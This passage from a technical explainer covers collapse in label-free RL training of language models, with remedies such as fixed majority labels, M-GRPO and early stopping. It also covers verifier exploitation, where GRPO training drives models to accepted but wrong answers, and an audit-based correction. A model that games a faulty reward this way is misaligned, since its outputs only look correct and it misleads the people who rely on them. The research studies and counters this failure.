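If half of the problems favour + and half favour −, the average is zero and only the first term acts. Suppose sampling noise then shifts all the problems slightly toward +. As long as $p$ lies between about 0.21 and 0.79, $F$ rises with the logit, so problems that favour + push harder for + and those that favour − push less hard for −. The average becomes positive and the shift grows. Once the model is confident about most problems, the effect reverses and the shift dies away.

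Collapse therefore depends on a race. If the model becomes confident about individual problems quickly, it keeps different answers for different problems. With more problems this takes longer, which gives the shared preference more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, the critical number of problems was roughly

$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\,\ln\!\big(F^*/F_0\big)}$$

where $F_0$ is the size of the push at the start and $F^*=0.096$ is its largest possible value. If $\lambda=0.1$ and the leading answer to each problem starts at 62%, the formula gives about 510 problems. The simulated transition was at 536.

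The same model can be used to calculate the effect of adding a likelihood loss. Suppose the loss is averaged over the responses that agree with the majority. With three responses, its average push is exactly $F$, and Ding shows that GRPO's is $\sqrt2\,F$. Adding the loss to GRPO therefore makes the logits change faster but leaves the ratio $F^*/F_0$ unchanged, so the critical number of problems would stay the same, apart from the effect of extra sampling noise. This calculation covers only the simplified model, and no experiment here has confirmed it for a language model.

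Ding tested the mechanism on a small Transformer trained to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ordinary versions often collapsed into giving the same answer to every input, and did so more often when trained on more problems. A version designed to cancel any preference for one answer shared across inputs never collapsed. When Ding added a shared preference back in, the collapse returned.

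This is good evidence that a shared preference can cause collapse, but the theory wasn't accurate enough to predict individual outcomes. The best predictions made before training were correct in 71% of cases and underestimated how often collapse occurred. A bonus for balanced answers across problems prevented the network from always giving the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network began to follow another pattern unrelated to the task.

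### Labels that change more slowly

If collapse comes from a model changing its own labels, slowing or stopping those changes should help. Shafayat and colleagues used the original model's majority answers as fixed labels throughout training. Training was much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as when the labels were updated. Some of the fixed labels must have been wrong, since the model's majority answers aren't always right. Training can evidently work despite such errors when no single behaviour earns reward on every problem.

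They also trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems. Accuracy kept improving over three passes through the data and roughly matched that of training on the full set with true answers. Choosing the problems with the largest majorities worked, and it requires no true answers. The result fits Ding's theory, in which problems the model answers confidently resist a shared shift.

*M-GRPO* (Bai, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes the labels change slowly instead. It keeps a second copy of the model, whose weights are an exponential moving average of the trained model's weights, typically moving 1% of the way toward them at each step. The copy supplies a quarter of the responses in each vote. The method also removes responses with unusually low entropy before the vote.

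Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on MATH problems without the true answers. The table gives accuracy in percent. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 34.4 |
| SRT, best checkpoint | 79.2 | 12.5 | 11.7 | 38.3 |
| SRT, final checkpoint | 47.5 | 7.5 | 8.8 | 28.5 |
| M-GRPO with entropy filter, final checkpoint | 79.8 | 14.6 | 14.2 | 39.7 |

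M-GRPO's main benefit was avoiding the collapse. Its final scores were only slightly higher than SRT's best, and the differences on AIME were less than one problem out of 30. Another row in the published results appears to be mislabeled and to show M-GRPO without the filter. It scores 79.7% on MATH-500, which suggests that the slow copy accounts for most of the benefit. Bai and colleagues found that adding more votes to SRT, by contrast, only delayed its collapse.

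Collapse is still possible in principle with the slow copy. Of the 32 responses per problem, eight votes come from the copy and 24 from the current model, so the copy can't change the winning answer when the current model's responses all agree. The copy also gradually takes on the current model's changes, so both could end up answering "0" to every problem, and every response would still earn full reward.

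Another option is answer masking, which leaves the tokens of the final answer out of the loss. This would remove the direct push toward a default answer such as "0", but the loss would still reinforce the text before the answer, which can commit the model to the same result. In the self-distillation runs that collapsed into repeating "boxed", masking a random 75% of tokens reduced the damage but left performance far below its starting level. This is only indirect evidence, because those runs used a different loss and the masking didn't target the answer tokens.

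### Checks against a separate measure of correctness

A more dependable approach is to use information that the faulty reward doesn't contain. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, and used their true answers only to decide when to stop training. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so these problems were enough to save a model close to its best. Early stopping avoids the collapse but doesn't correct the reward, so the model can't keep improving after that point.

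Moya and colleagues prove that no method can reliably correct the problem from the training record alone. Suppose a verifier accepts two answers, one right and one wrong. Swapping which one is right would leave the prompts, samples, rewards and gradients unchanged. Any rule based on that record would therefore make the same update in both cases, and if it suppressed the wrong answer in one, it would suppress the right answer in the other. This applies to KL penalties and other regularisers too. A sudden change in entropy or KL divergence can still be a useful warning, as it was with SRT, but it doesn't show which accepted answers are wrong.

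Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are really correct. The training program uses the audits to estimate which change in the weights would make exploits less likely. It removes the part of that change that would affect the overall acceptance rate, then applies the rest alongside the GRPO update. If exploits become less likely while acceptance keeps rising as before, correct answers must become more likely.

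The table gives results for the two-digit verifier, averaged over five seeds. "Simple correction" applies the estimated change without protecting the acceptance rate.

| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 |
| Simple correction, all accepted answers audited | 99.7 | 98.4 |
| Protected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9 | 97.2 |
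| Simple correction, one quarter audited | 99.5 | 96.1 |
| Protected correction, one quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 |

With the protected correction, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. Protecting the acceptance rate helped early in training. After five rounds with full auditing, correctness on a separate set of prompts was 85.0% with the protection and 65.6% without it. By the end of training, the simple correction did at least as well as the protected one.

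The conditions for these audits were unusually favourable. A program knew the exact right answer to every problem, and every accepted answer had the same chance of an audit, so no type of exploit could go undetected for long. Moya and colleagues also used a small neural policy to simulate audits of a fixed set of answers. When that set covered only a small share of the exploits, exploits remained common at the end of training.
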